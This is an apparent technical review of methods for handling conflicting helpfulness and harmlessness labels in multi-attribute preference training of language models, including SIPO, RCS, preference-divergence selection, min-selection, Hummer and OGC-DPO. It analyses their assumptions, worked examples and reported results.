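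The percentages aren't comparable because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A 97% gain would be smaller than the loss in helpfulness if the starting score were 0.2, but very large if it were 10. Averages can also hide failures on HelpSteer, where some new responses may be more correct but less detailed than the originals, or the reverse. Li and colleagues don't report how many responses beat both originals according to the public reward models.

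Another of their appendix experiments suggests that the BeaverTails responses mostly move along a trade-off. They changed the weight vectors used to generate candidates and measured the average scores of the resulting responses. (The caption lists harmlessness first, but the scores fit the other results only if helpfulness comes first.)

| Weights on helpfulness during sampling | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
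|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 3.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 3.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.61 | 4.75 |
| 0, 1 | 1.31 | 6.66 |
| 0.6 | 3.89 | −2.89 |

Apart from the first two rows, which are nearly identical, every gain in one attribute comes with a loss in the other. If the filter reliably found responses that beat both originals, the sampling weights could still shift the balance between attributes, but helpfulness would not fall to 1.31 when the more helpful originals averaged well above 3.

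### How noisy scores let false winners through

When a filter tests several candidates per prompt, each one can pass by mistake. Suppose each candidate's measured lead over the better original on each attribute has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, independent across candidates and attributes. The table shows how often at least one candidate appears to beat both originals when none really does.

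| Candidates | All worse by 1 on both attributes | All better by 1 on one attribute, worse by 1 on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |
| 16 | 34% | 90% |
| 64 | 80% | Over 99% |

In the last column, as in the BeaverTails result, the new responses are safer but less helpful. With only four candidates, the filter would find a false winner for 44% of such prompts. Sampling more candidates produces more false winners, so a rising success rate doesn't show that the model has learned to write dominating responses. As in RCS, choosing the highest-scoring survivor also favors responses whose scores are too high.

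SIPO accepts any positive lead, but a minimum lead would help. In the same example, requiring an estimated lead of at least 1 on each attribute reduces the 44% to 4%, but it would also reject many responses that really beat both originals by a small amount.

Real errors are neither independent nor equally large for all responses. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model's reliability depends on the size of the reward it gives, and they improved reinforcement learning by dropping responses in the unreliable ranges (*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*). In SIPO, the errors probably also correlate with the text, because the same models write and score it. If the helpfulness model overvalues confident-sounding answers, it will write more of them and give them high scores. Using independent reward models at step 5 would remove that link, but this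 would require obtaining them.

### Which parts of SIPO matter

The filter was useful despite its errors. Li and colleagues replaced it with a random selection of the same number of rewritten responses, and the resulting models did worse on both datasets. On HelpSteer, they did worse than plain MOD at some weights, even though MOD needs no second round of training. Step 6 always labels the new response as better, so more pairs are mislabeled without the filter.

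Removing the review and rewriting steps hurt performance less. These steps helped more on HelpSteer than on BeaverTails, which would make sense if detail is easier to add than safety. The longer review prompts did not fit within Alpaca-7B's 512-token limit, so Li and colleagues ran SIPO on that model without rewriting, and SIPO still beat the other methods on BeaverTails.

They also tried different ways of pairing the responses. Here $y_c$ is the new response, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the better and worse originals on the attribute the model is learning.

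| Pairs in the second round | Result |
|---|---|
| $y_c$ over $y_w$, and $y_c$ over $y_l$ (SIPO) | Best or equal best |
| $y_c$ over $y_w$ | Equal on BeaverTails, worse on HelpSteer |
| $y_c$ over $y_w$, and $y_w$ over $y_l$ | Worse than SIPO |
| $y_w$ over $y_l$ | Worst, and below MOD on HelpSteer |

Li and colleagues attribute the last two results to the conflict between attributes in the pairs of $y_w$ over $y_l$. Overfitting could also explain them, because the models had already trained on these pairs for three epochs in the first round, and a second round may do harm whether or not the attributes conflict. Conflicting pairs can still be useful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they made up 50% to 60% of the pairs that Vu and colleagues' method selected as most informative.

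The pairing experiment also can't separate the effect of removing conflicts from the effect of adding good responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the choice of rejected ones often matters less. SIPO gives each model better chosen responses, which might have helped even if the data had contained no conflicts.

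The strongest evidence against this simpler explanation comes from running SIPO on consistent pairs, where it brought no improvement and the models sometimes did worse than plain MOD. If good new responses were all that mattered, they should have helped here too. The comparison would be more convincing with scores for the new responses, because they may have been no better than the preferred response in each pair. That response is already better than the other on both attributes, which may have left less room for improvement.

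### Stronger teachers

Li and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write the new responses. It should find dominating responses that a 7-billion-parameter model can't write. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) takes this approach for tutoring with Claude Sonnet 4, which had been the most accurate of the tested models at judging which tutor response was better. Claude revises every suboptimal response to try to improve four teaching qualities at once, and the revision becomes the chosen response in a new pair. This task is easier than SIPO's because the revision has to beat only one response. Labeling the revision this way relies on the assumption that a strong model's revision improves all four qualities.

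Training on a stronger model's responses may even make a model less safe. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only where the responses came from. The models complied with harmful requests most often when the chosen response came from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model being trained. They complied least often when the model being trained had written both responses and a reward model had picked the best and worst. The source of the responses made hardly any difference on general benchmarks.

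Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcut learning. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could easily tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The model could reduce the loss by imitating GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. Requiring the chosen response to be better on every attribute doesn't prevent this, because such a response can still be recognisable by its style.

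SIPO's pairs could have a milder version of the same problem. The trained model writes the chosen response, but the rejected responses come from the original dataset and were written by other models. Fine-tuning on the dataset's responses beforehand should narrow the difference in style, though rewriting may widen it again. Pairing the new response with one of the model's own failed candidates would avoid the mismatch, but the pair would then include neither side of the original conflict.

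## Do rules weaker than dominance work as well?

Few responses beat both sides of a conflicting pair, and a dominance filter discards much of the data. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* criticises training only on non-conflicting pairs as sample-inefficient. Several groups have therefore tried rules that tolerate some disagreement between attributes, with mixed results. In the most direct comparison, choosing pairs by average score alone gave worse models than also requiring dominance. In another, removing one attribute from the dominance rule raised the average result. The remaining rules have done well against other baselines, but their developers did not compare them with a dominance filter.

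To see how the rules differ, take four of the responses from the RCS example and add a score for truthfulness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 |
| b | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| e | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8.3 |
| f | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.3 |

Response e dominates f, and the other five pairs conflict. The next table shows what each rule keeps. The row for preference divergence assumes that every label is based on helpfulness alone.

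| Rule | Pairs kept, chosen response first | Where the chosen response is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | e over f | Nowhere |
| Preference divergence, best half | e over b, e over f, f over b | Harmlessness, by 1 against b for e and by 4 for f |
| Largest gap in average score | e over b | Harmlessness, by 1 |
| RCS without the helpfulness condition | e over a | Helpfulness, by 1 |
| RCS without the harmlessness condition | e over b | Harmlessness, by 1 |
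| Min-selection | e over a | Helpfulness, by 1 |
| Hummer | All six | On at least one attribute in five of the six |

### Preference divergence

Zhang and colleagues' data selection method is for datasets in which each pair has a label for only one attribute. It measures how strongly the other attributes support that label.

The measure comes from the DPO loss for several attributes. Suppose there are $K$ attributes and the goal is to maximise their average reward. Let $\Delta r_j$ be the chosen response's lead on attribute $j$. The exact solution of the RLHF problem then gives the best model a margin of

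$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \Delta r_j.$$

If attribute $k$ supplied the label, we can solve for its lead:

$$\Delta r_k = Kz - \sum_{j\neq k}\Delta r_j.$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma(Kz + \text{PD}), \qquad \text{PD} = -\sum_{j\neq k}\Delta r_j.$$

Zhang and colleagues call PD the preference divergence and the loss direct fine-grained preference optimization (DFPO). DFPO equals the MODPO loss with equal weights, so it already gives less weight to pairs with a higher PD. The selection method replaces this gradual weighting with a cut-off. It ranks the pairs by PD, keeps a fixed share with the most negative values, and trains on those with ordinary DPO.

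In the example, e scores 1 point lower than b on harmlessness and 6 points higher on truthfulness, so the PD for e over b is −5. The PD for e over f, the only pair with dominance, is −4, so the rule ranks the conflicting pair above it. The ranking also depends on which attribute is used to label the pair. If e and b had been labelled by truthfulness, the PD would be −2. If they had been labelled by harmlessness, b would be the chosen response and the PD would be +9.

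Zhang and colleagues interpret a positive PD as a conflict with the majority of the other attributes. But PD adds up the sizes of the leads instead of counting attributes, so one large lead can outweigh several small deficits.

With two attributes, a negative PD is equivalent to strict dominance, because there is only one other attribute. With more attributes, a negative PD is a weaker condition. If 15 attributes are unrelated, half of all pairs still have a negative PD, but only 0.006% are consistent on all 15.

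A negative PD guarantees that a pair's label is right for someone who weights the attributes equally, but not for every weight vector, as dominance does. For example, someone who puts more than 82% of the weight on harmlessness and splits the rest evenly would prefer b to e.

#### Estimating the other attributes' leads

Since each pair has only one label, Zhang and colleagues have to estimate its leads on the other attributes:

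1. Train a small reward model for each attribute on 30% of the data. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, with a different system prompt for each attribute.
2. Use these models to score the pairs that other attributes labelled.
3. Divide each lead by a value near the largest for that attribute, and limit the result to between −1 and 1. This puts the attributes on a comparable scale.
4. Add up the leads and reverse the sign.

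Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, so without correction, long answers would score well on every attribute. To correct for this, the method balances the training data between pairs whose chosen response is longer and pairs whose chosen response is shorter. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the difference in length, both when training the reward models and when scoring pairs.

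Because the same penalty appears at both stages, a reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would learn to cancel it. The penalty probably works as an initial bias against length that a single epoch of training only partly removes. It seemed to help Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, where the win rate was 9.3% when training on all the pairs, 11.7% without the penalty, and 13.8% with it.

#### Results with 30% of the data

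Zhang and colleagues built 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback and 18,010 from the HelpSteer datasets, and labeled each pair by one randomly chosen attribute. They kept 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 50% of the HelpSteer pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer | Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer |
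|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 14.00 | 8.25 | 9.12 | 9.12 |
| All pairs, one attribute's label each | 21.14 | 9.97 | 15.60 | 10.63 |
| All pairs, relabelled by average rating | 22.21 | 9.55 | 15.74 | 12.19 |
| All pairs, DFPO loss | 24.73 | 10.35 | 18.42 | 12.26 |
| Random subset | 19.56 | 8.50 | 16.03 | 10.69 |
| Lowest-PD subset | 26.11 | 12.13 | 22.17 | 12.98 |

Training on the lowest-PD subset gave the best results in all four columns. For Llama on UltraFeedback, it also took 18.6 GPU-hours, including selection, compared with 33.6 for ordinary DPO on all the data. Its advantage over the DFPO loss is less certain, because the two methods scored 1.24 and 1.25 for Llama on UltraFeedback when another language model compared answers on five other test sets.

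The UltraFeedback results above come from a version in which 10% of the labels contradicted the overall preference. When Zhang and colleagues raised that share to 30%, Llama's win rate with all the pairs fell from 21.1% to 16.4%. With the lowest-PD subset, it fell only from 26.1% to 24.7%. A random subset scored 18.8% at 30%, so part of the lowest-PD subset's advantage over the full data came from training on less of this data.

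They also tried training on the pairs with the *highest* PD. At the 30% conflict level, this produced a model worse than the one they started with. The selection methods ranked in the same order in a similar test on a private dataset of sales scripts for Taobao's live shopping service. On a scale where 1 means equal to the starting model, the model trained on the half of the data with the lowest PD scored 1.53, compared with 1.32 for a random half and 0.93 for the half with the highest PD. The model trained on all the data scored 1.33.

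These tests provide little evidence about trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues see conflict as mainly a data-quality problem, and the way they built the UltraFeedback and HelpSteer pairs suits that view. Every pair contains the response with the highest average rating for its prompt, so a label that the other attributes strongly oppose probably marks the better response as the worse one. Discarding such labels does little harm. But helpfulness and harmlessness can really conflict, and then summing the attributes means choosing how much each should count.

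The evaluation also measures overall quality, so it can't show whether a model improved on one attribute and declined on another.

#### What the optimality theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about choosing a fixed share of the pairs for DPO to minimise the DFPO loss on the whole dataset. They derive an upper and a lower bound on this loss, and prove that selecting the pairs with the most negative PD values minimises both.

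The theorem assumes that the true rewards are known and lie between 0 and some maximum $r$. It also assumes that the trained model's margins on the selected pairs lie between $c_1$ and $c_2$, and that its average margin on the rest is at most $c_0$. These must satisfy

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,r \leq c_2 - c_0.$$

For four attributes with rewards between 0 and 1, the difference on the right must be at least 1.5. The proof of the upper bound also requires $c_1$ to be positive, which means the model must learn to prefer the chosen response in every selected pair. The theorem's statement omits this condition.

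Even under these assumptions, the selected subset may not have the lowest loss. The true value can fall anywhere between the bounds, so another subset could have higher bounds but a lower loss. The proof also keeps $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ fixed while the subset changes, even though they describe a model trained on that subset. The theorem makes the rule plausible, but the experiments are better evidence for it.

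### Average score with and without dominance

PD adds up the attributes other than the one that supplied the label. The "average gap" rule, which Xu and colleagues compared with RCS in sequential training, averages all the attributes, including that one.

Their experiments on learning all the attributes at once provide a cleaner comparison. The average rule and RCS both select the pair with the largest gap in average reward. The only difference is that RCS considers only pairs in which one response strictly dominates the other. In the example, the average rule picks the pair e over b, while RCS has to pick e over f.

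| Attributes learned together | Selection | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Average gap | 94.03 | 70.06 | – |
| Two | RCS | 96.34 | 77.01 | – |
| Three | Average gap | 87.88 | 71.05 | 66.19 |
| Three | RCS | 92.30 | 74.90 | 68.89 |
| Four, including conciseness | Average gap | 96.15 | 60.12 | 68.02 |
| Four, including conciseness | RCS | 99.23 | 64.84 | 71.85 |

RCS scored higher in all eight comparisons. With four attributes, its answers were also slightly shorter, with an average length of 1,234 against 1,268. These results are the best evidence that requiring dominance helps beyond requiring a large average gap.

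On HelpSteer2, requiring dominance lowered helpfulness by 7 points compared with a rule that ignored harmlessness. Selecting pairs by their average gap already gives up some of the helpfulness gap for harmlessness, so requiring dominance as well reduces that gap by less.

### Dropping one attribute from the rule

A dominance rule can also omit an attribute. Xu and colleagues tested this in the last stage of sequential training, when the model was learning truthfulness after having learned harmlessness and helpfulness from the original data. They ran RCS with all three attributes in the rule, then without helpfulness, then without harmlessness.

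The example shows why a shorter rule might help. With all three attributes, the only pair is e over f, which has a truthfulness gap of 1. Without the helpfulness condition, e also beats a, and the gap rises to 3. Without the harmlessness condition, e beats b, and the gap rises to 6.

| Attributes in the rule | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62.11 | 76.14 | 68.07 | 68.77 |
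| Harmlessness and truthfulness | 72.30 | 72.90 | 68.05 | 71.08 |
| Helpfulness and truthfulness | 55.19 | 77.90 | 68.19 | 67.09 |

Truthfulness hardly changed, so the model does not seem to have learned more of it from larger gaps. Removing the helpfulness condition raised the harmless rate by 10 points and lowered helpfulness by 3 points. Removing the harmlessness condition lowered the harmless rate by 7 points and raised helpfulness by 2 points.

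The rule without helpfulness therefore had a better average than full RCS, possibly because it accepts pairs with a larger lead in harmlessness, such as e over a, where the lead is 5 instead of 3. Harmlessness also had the most room to recover, because training on the original helpfulness data had damaged it.

Dropping an attribute leaves it unprotected, so this approach works only if developers know which attribute can decline without much harm. It also can't make an attribute matter less without ignoring it entirely. The rule without helpfulness would accept a pair whether the chosen response was one point less helpful than the rejected one or far less helpful.

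### Choosing by the weakest attribute

Min-selection ranks each response by its lowest score. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) chooses the top-ranked response and rejects the bottom-ranked one. If two responses have the same lowest score, the one with the higher total ranks first.

The rule is the extreme case of a family of averages. For scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the generalised mean is

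$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j r_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit $p \to -\infty$ only the lowest score matters. In the example, response e ranks first under both the ordinary average and min-selection, but the average ranks b last, while min-selection rejects a. Response a's harmlessness score of 3 already puts it below b at $p = -2$.

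The resulting pair, e over a, conflicts because a is more helpful. Most pairs should not conflict, though. If two attributes are unrelated and their scores are spread evenly, then 76% of the time the response that min-selection chooses from eight candidates dominates the one it rejects. The rule also never prefers a dominated response to the one that dominates it.

Tu and colleagues describe the rejected response as the most lopsided one, but it may instead be equally bad on every attribute, because such a response also has a very low minimum score.

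Unlike dominance, the rule depends on the scoring scale because it compares scores across attributes, such as a harmlessness score of 3 with a helpfulness score of 4. DPO's implicit rewards are unsuitable for this because they contain an unknown prompt term that can differ between attributes. The rule also uses only the lowest score, so a bland answer scoring 4 on all three attributes would rank above response a.

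#### Results in emotional support and negotiation

Tu and colleagues tested the method on emotional support conversations and price negotiations. Each task had one attribute for warmth and one for practical results, meaning specific, usable help in emotional support and a good deal for the seller in negotiation. For each turn, they generated eight replies, using temporary prompts that asked for different styles, such as a focus on the task or on rapport. A Llama-3.1-8B judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 on both attributes. They dropped a turn if the chosen reply's lower score and the rejected reply's lower score differed by less than 0.25. They then trained with ordinary DPO on the remaining pairs, 1,956 for emotional support and 725 for negotiation.

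On 406 held-out emotional support turns, the score for practical help rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the score for warmth rose from 0.47 to 0.71, compared with a model fine-tuned on human replies. The average of each reply's lower score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and the average gap between a reply's two scores fell from 0.26 to 0.16. In negotiation, where training started directly from Gemma-3-27B, the lower score rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

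The advantage did not always last through whole conversations with a simulated partner. Against the fine-tuned emotional support model, MINT's lead in the lower score was 0.235 on the first turn and still averaged 0.145 over ten turns. Against the model without fine-tuning, MINT led by 0.328 at first, but the lead disappeared by the fifth turn. In negotiation, the lead shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that min-selection helps in proportion to the starting model's imbalance.

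It is less clear that min-selection itself caused the gains. Both attributes improved in both settings, but training on the best of eight replies might improve both under many selection rules. Tu and colleagues argue that weighted sums sacrifice the weaker attribute, but they report no model trained on pairs chosen by a weighted sum. The same judge selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write what that judge scores highly. It gave human sellers only 0.275 for deal quality, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding that MINT's emotional support was better balanced than human supporters'.

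### Assigning each pair to one attribute

*Hummer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an older approach, tries to limit competition between attributes when building the dataset. GPT-4 compared 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and named the quality that decided each comparison. This produced 37 attributes, which GPT-4 reduced to six that were meant to conflict less: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. It scored the responses on all six, and each pair was assigned to the attribute with the largest score gap between its two responses. A stricter version, Hummer-F, drops pairs whose largest gap is below 0.5 and keeps about 80% of the data.

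This rule removes contradictory labels for the same pair, because each pair gets only one. The responses still conflict, and the labels can contradict one another across pairs. In the example, b beats a on harmlessness, a beats f on helpfulness, and f beats b on truthfulness. Each is the largest gap for its pair, so the labels form a cycle, which dominance can never produce. No single reward score can satisfy all three labels, yet Wu and colleagues train a single reward model on all the attributes.

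To measure conflict, they trained a reward model on all the attributes, trained a copy further on just one, and recorded how far the copy's accuracy fell on the others. Their metric averages the squares of these drops. It was 67 for UltraFeedback and 85 for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, but only 14 for Hummer. A sampling method that gives more training data to attributes with below-average accuracy reduced Hummer's score to 11.

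Hummer and UltraFeedback differ both in their attributes and in how pairs are assigned to them, so comparing them can't show which difference reduced the interference. Less interference also didn't make the reward model much more accurate in general. On the benchmark RewardBench, the model trained on Hummer scored 68.6% and the one trained on UltraFeedback scored 68.3%. The sampling method raised the Hummer model's score to 71.5%.

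Wu and colleagues ran one test on language models trained with these reward models. They trained each reward model further on a single attribute, then fine-tuned the language models on ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken safety training. Emphasizing one attribute raised the rate of very harmful answers by an average of 0.4 percentage points with Hummer, 1.4 with UltraFeedback and 1.7 with Anthropic's data. The increase was smallest with Hummer, but the difference is small compared with the rate of about 12% that the fine-tuned models had without this emphasis.

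## Does removing conflicts erase the information about trade-offs?

Preference data can contain two kinds of information about trade-offs. One is the weight a person gives each attribute. The other is how responses that suit different weights differ, such as a detailed but risky answer and a cautious one. A dominance filter removes most of the evidence about people's weights. Whether a model can still learn how the responses differ depends on the training method. DPO soups trained only on consistent pairs can't be steered by changing the weights, but models trained with MODPO or RCS can, at least to some extent.

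### What a preference reveals about someone's weights

The earlier responses a = (8, 3) and b = (4, 9) are scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. Someone who prefers a to b must put a weight above 0.6 on helpfulness. If the same person prefers e = (7, 8) to a, the weight must also be below 0.83. For any conflicting pair in which one response leads by $g$ on helpfulness and trails by $h$ on harmlessness, the threshold is $h/(g+h)$. A few well-chosen pairs can narrow the weight to a small range.

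A consistent pair has no threshold. Response a beats d = (3, 2) at every weight, so anyone who always picks the response with the higher weighted score would give the same label whatever their weights.

Real people are less reliable, and their mistakes contain some information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the scores are the true rewards and helpfulness has weight $w$, a person prefers a to d with probability $\sigma(1+4w)$ and a to b with probability $\sigma(10w-6)$.

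| Weight on helpfulness | Prefers a to d (consistent) | Prefers a to b (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 88% |

A researcher could still estimate the weight with enough labels on a and d. Near a weight of 0.5, it would take about 27 of them to match the information in one label on a and b. This comparison uses Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number. If a response leads by the same amount on both attributes, even noisy labels give no information about the weight, because the weighted lead is the same at every weight.

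This loss matters only when the labels reflect how someone weighed the attributes. The single overall preference in PKU-SafeRLHF does, because annotators had to trade helpfulness off against harmlessness, so anyone who wants to learn from those labels how people balance the two needs the conflicting pairs. BeaverTails labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which leaves a developer who trains on those labels to choose the weights.

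### Identical labels make identical models

Suppose every pair of responses in a dataset has a label for each attribute, with no ties, and a filter removes all the conflicting pairs. In every remaining pair, the response labelled more helpful is also labelled more harmless, so the two attributes have identical DPO losses.

Three of the four common training methods then stop responding to the weights:

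- Loss weighting minimises $w_1\mathcal{L} + w_2\mathcal{L}$, which equals $\mathcal{L}$ because the weights sum to one.
- DPO soups average two copies of the same model, and the average is that model again.
- MOD multiplies $\pi^{w_1}$ by $\pi^{w_2}$, which gives back $\pi$.

If the two training runs use different random seeds, the models will differ slightly, but not in ways related to helpfulness or harmlessness. Ties can preserve a little steering because the ordinary dominance rule keeps pairs of responses that tie on helpfulness and differ on harmlessness, and these pairs are labeled only for harmlessness. The strict rule drops them.

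MODPO can escape the problem because it uses the size of each lead as well as its direction. Response a leads d by 5 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and b leads d by 1 and 7. The best margins are therefore

$$z^*(\text{a over d}) = 1 + 4w, \qquad z^*(\text{b over d}) = 7 - 6w.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the margin of a over b, $10w - 6$, which changes sign at $w = 0.6$. A model can thus learn the trade-off between a and b from two consistent pairs, without a direct comparison of a and b. But this requires accurate sizes for the leads on both attributes. MODPO gets the harmlessness leads from a reward model, but the helpfulness leads only from labels. With one helpfulness label per pair, the model cannot learn that a leads d by much more than b does.

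RCS preserves information about trade-offs when developers use the weights to choose pairs. If only a, b and d are available, the consistent pairs are a over d and b over d. The pair with the larger weighted gap is a over d when $w$ is above 0.6 and b over d when it is below. Every pair in the training data is consistent, but the chosen responses still reflect the weights. Xu and colleagues tested this by training on helpfulness and harmlessness together with three different weightings.

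| Weight on helpfulness | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.50 | 71.05 |
| 0.5 | 96.34 | 77.01 |
| 0.8 | 93.84 | 78.75 |

The scores move in the intended directions, by 4 points on harmlessness and 8 on helpfulness. Each weighting needs its own set of pairs and its own training run, though the sampled responses and their scores can be reused.

SIPO keeps its ability to steer for a different reason. In the second round of training, Li and colleagues use the same labels for every attribute, but each model starts from its own first-round version, which was trained on data that included the conflicting pairs. That version also serves as its reference model, so the differences between the models can survive. SIPO's steering therefore depends on the original conflicts, even though the method is meant to repair the damage they do.

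Another way to keep both sides of a conflict is to state the preference in the prompt. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) trains a model on two answers to the same scenario, each written for one of two opposing preferences. The labels do not contradict each other, because the prompt specifies which preference applies. The paper argues that these opposing pairs are particularly informative about how a person's preferences vary, which is the opposite of the argument for filtering.

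### A test with a known front

Researchers can't check how much of the true Pareto front a language model misses on real prompts. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, avoided this problem with an artificial task in which the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ are both numbers between 0 and 1. They used two sets of reward functions:

| Set | First reward | Second reward |
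|---|---|---|
| A | $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ | $-\sin x - y^2$ |
| B | $(x+y)^2$ | $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$ |

For each random pair of responses, Agnihotri and colleagues drew one label per reward from the Bradley-Terry model. They kept the pairs on which the two labels agreed and trained a small neural network on them with DPO. The network missed large parts of the front for both sets of rewards. They explain that the agreeing pairs leave out every comparison with a meaningful trade-off.

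In set A, the first reward peaks at $y = 0.25$ and the second at $y = 0$. Every response between those values is on the front, and every response above 0.25 is worse than 0.25 on both rewards. If the labels contained no errors, five sixths of random pairs would be consistent. These pairs would teach the model to avoid responses above 0.25, but none of them would compare two responses below it. For any set of rewards, one response on the front cannot dominate another, so a dominance filter never keeps a direct comparison between the two.

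In Set B, the first reward always rises with $y$ and the second always falls, so every response is on the front and every pair conflicts. The two labels can agree only by chance, as they do 41% of the time when $x = 0.5$ and the responses are 0.9 and 0.1.

These accidental agreements are not pure noise. If the label errors are independent and $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$ are the leads of $y$ over $y'$, then

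$$P(y \text{ preferred} \mid \text{labels agree}) = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)} = \sigma(\Delta r_1 + \Delta r_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that each attribute's label favours $y$. With enough data, DPO on the agreeing pairs therefore aims for the same model as an equal weighting of the two rewards, with $\beta$ half as large. In set A, the highest combined reward is at about $y = 0.15$, which is on the front. Filtering noisy labels has kept one particular trade-off and lost the means to choose another.

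The network was trained for a single weighting, so its failure to cover the front is unsurprising. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because Agnihotri and colleagues compare DPO with a method that has direct access to the true reward functions. That method maximises the first reward while keeping the second above a minimum, so it can also reach points on the front that weighted sums can't. In set B, every weighted sum of the rewards is highest at either $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, so a model that always gives its highest-scoring response would miss everything in between, even if it had learned from all the pairs.

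#### Language models trained on agreeing pairs

Agnihotri and colleagues also trained five language models on conversation and summarisation tasks, with four combinations of two attributes. In 13 of these 20 settings, DPO on the agreeing pairs scored lower than MODPO on both attributes. It scored at least as high on both in 3 settings, and the other 4 results were mixed. The average normalised score was 0.35 for DPO on the agreeing pairs and 0.38 for MODPO. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the MODPO scores are the best from several weight vectors, while DPO on the agreeing pairs produces only one model.

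With three attributes, the order reversed, and DPO on the agreeing pairs outscored MODPO on helpfulness (0.18 to 0.04), humour (0.09 to −0.09) and harmlessness (0.11 to 0.08). Agnihotri and colleagues' own method, MOPO, maximises preference on one attribute while keeping the others above a minimum. It beat training on the agreeing pairs on both attributes in all 20 two-attribute settings, but it uses a different algorithm as well as different data. These results suggest that agreeing pairs can train a reasonable compromise model, though usually not the best one.

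### Putting some conflicts back

If conflicting pairs contain useful information, adding a few to a consistent dataset might help. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding mildly inconsistent pairs from the original UltraFeedback dataset to the pairs they had built from it with RCS. In these mildly inconsistent pairs, the chosen response's reward was lower than the rejected response's by less than 1. The model had already learned harmlessness and was now learning helpfulness.

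| Share of inconsistent pairs | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.42 | 71.13 | 77.78 |
| 5% | 83.07 | 71.67 | 77.37 |
| 10% | 82.11 | 73.04 | 77.58 |
| 20% | 75.00 | 74.28 | 74.64 |

Helpfulness rose with each addition and harmlessness fell. Going from 0% to 10% raised helpfulness by 1.9 points and lowered harmlessness by 2.3, which is worthwhile for anyone who gives helpfulness more than 55% of the weight. Going from 10% to 20% raised helpfulness by only 1.2 more points and lowered harmlessness by another 7.1, which is worthwhile only if helpfulness gets more than 85% of the weight.

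Xu and colleagues suggest that a small share of inconsistent pairs may help the model learn the trade-off between attributes. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the added pairs push the model towards more helpful but less safe answers. No mixture beat the purely consistent data on both attributes at once. The added pairs also came from the original dataset, while RCS draws mostly on newly sampled responses, so adding the same number of *consistent* original pairs would have been a useful control. The experiment does show that changing the share of conflicting pairs can crudely adjust the balance between attributes.

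### Conflicting pairs under a labelling budget

The strongest claim for keeping conflicting pairs comes from OGC-DPO, Vu and colleagues' active learning method, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labeled. The method's design matters because it produced the earlier finding that excluding conflicts lowered the average reward in all nine settings.

OGC-DPO treats each combination of a pair and an attribute as a separate question. It can ask which of two responses is more helpful without also asking which is safer. Training has six rounds, and each round works as follows:

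1. The current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. A small estimator for each attribute predicts the probability $p_k$ that attribute $k$ will prefer the first response.
3. The method compares $p_k$ with $q$, the probability that the model being trained implicitly gives to the same preference. The expected DPO gradient is proportional to $q - p_k$.
4. It multiplies the size of this difference by a measure of novelty, which is lower when the attribute already has labels that would change the model in a similar direction.
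5. It picks the highest-scoring question, updates the novelty measure and repeats until it has 300 questions.
6. It obtains the labels and trains the model on them with DPO.

The first round picks questions at random, because the estimators have not learned anything yet.

#### Why conflicting pairs keep being selected

Vu and colleagues argue that conflicting pairs never stop producing updates. Suppose the helpfulness estimator gives the first response a 90% chance of being preferred and the harmlessness estimator gives it 20%. No value of $q$ can match both, and the best compromise, 0.55, differs from each by 0.35. In general, $q$ must differ from at least one estimate by at least half the gap between them. On a consistent pair, by contrast, the model can match both attributes, and their expected gradients then vanish.

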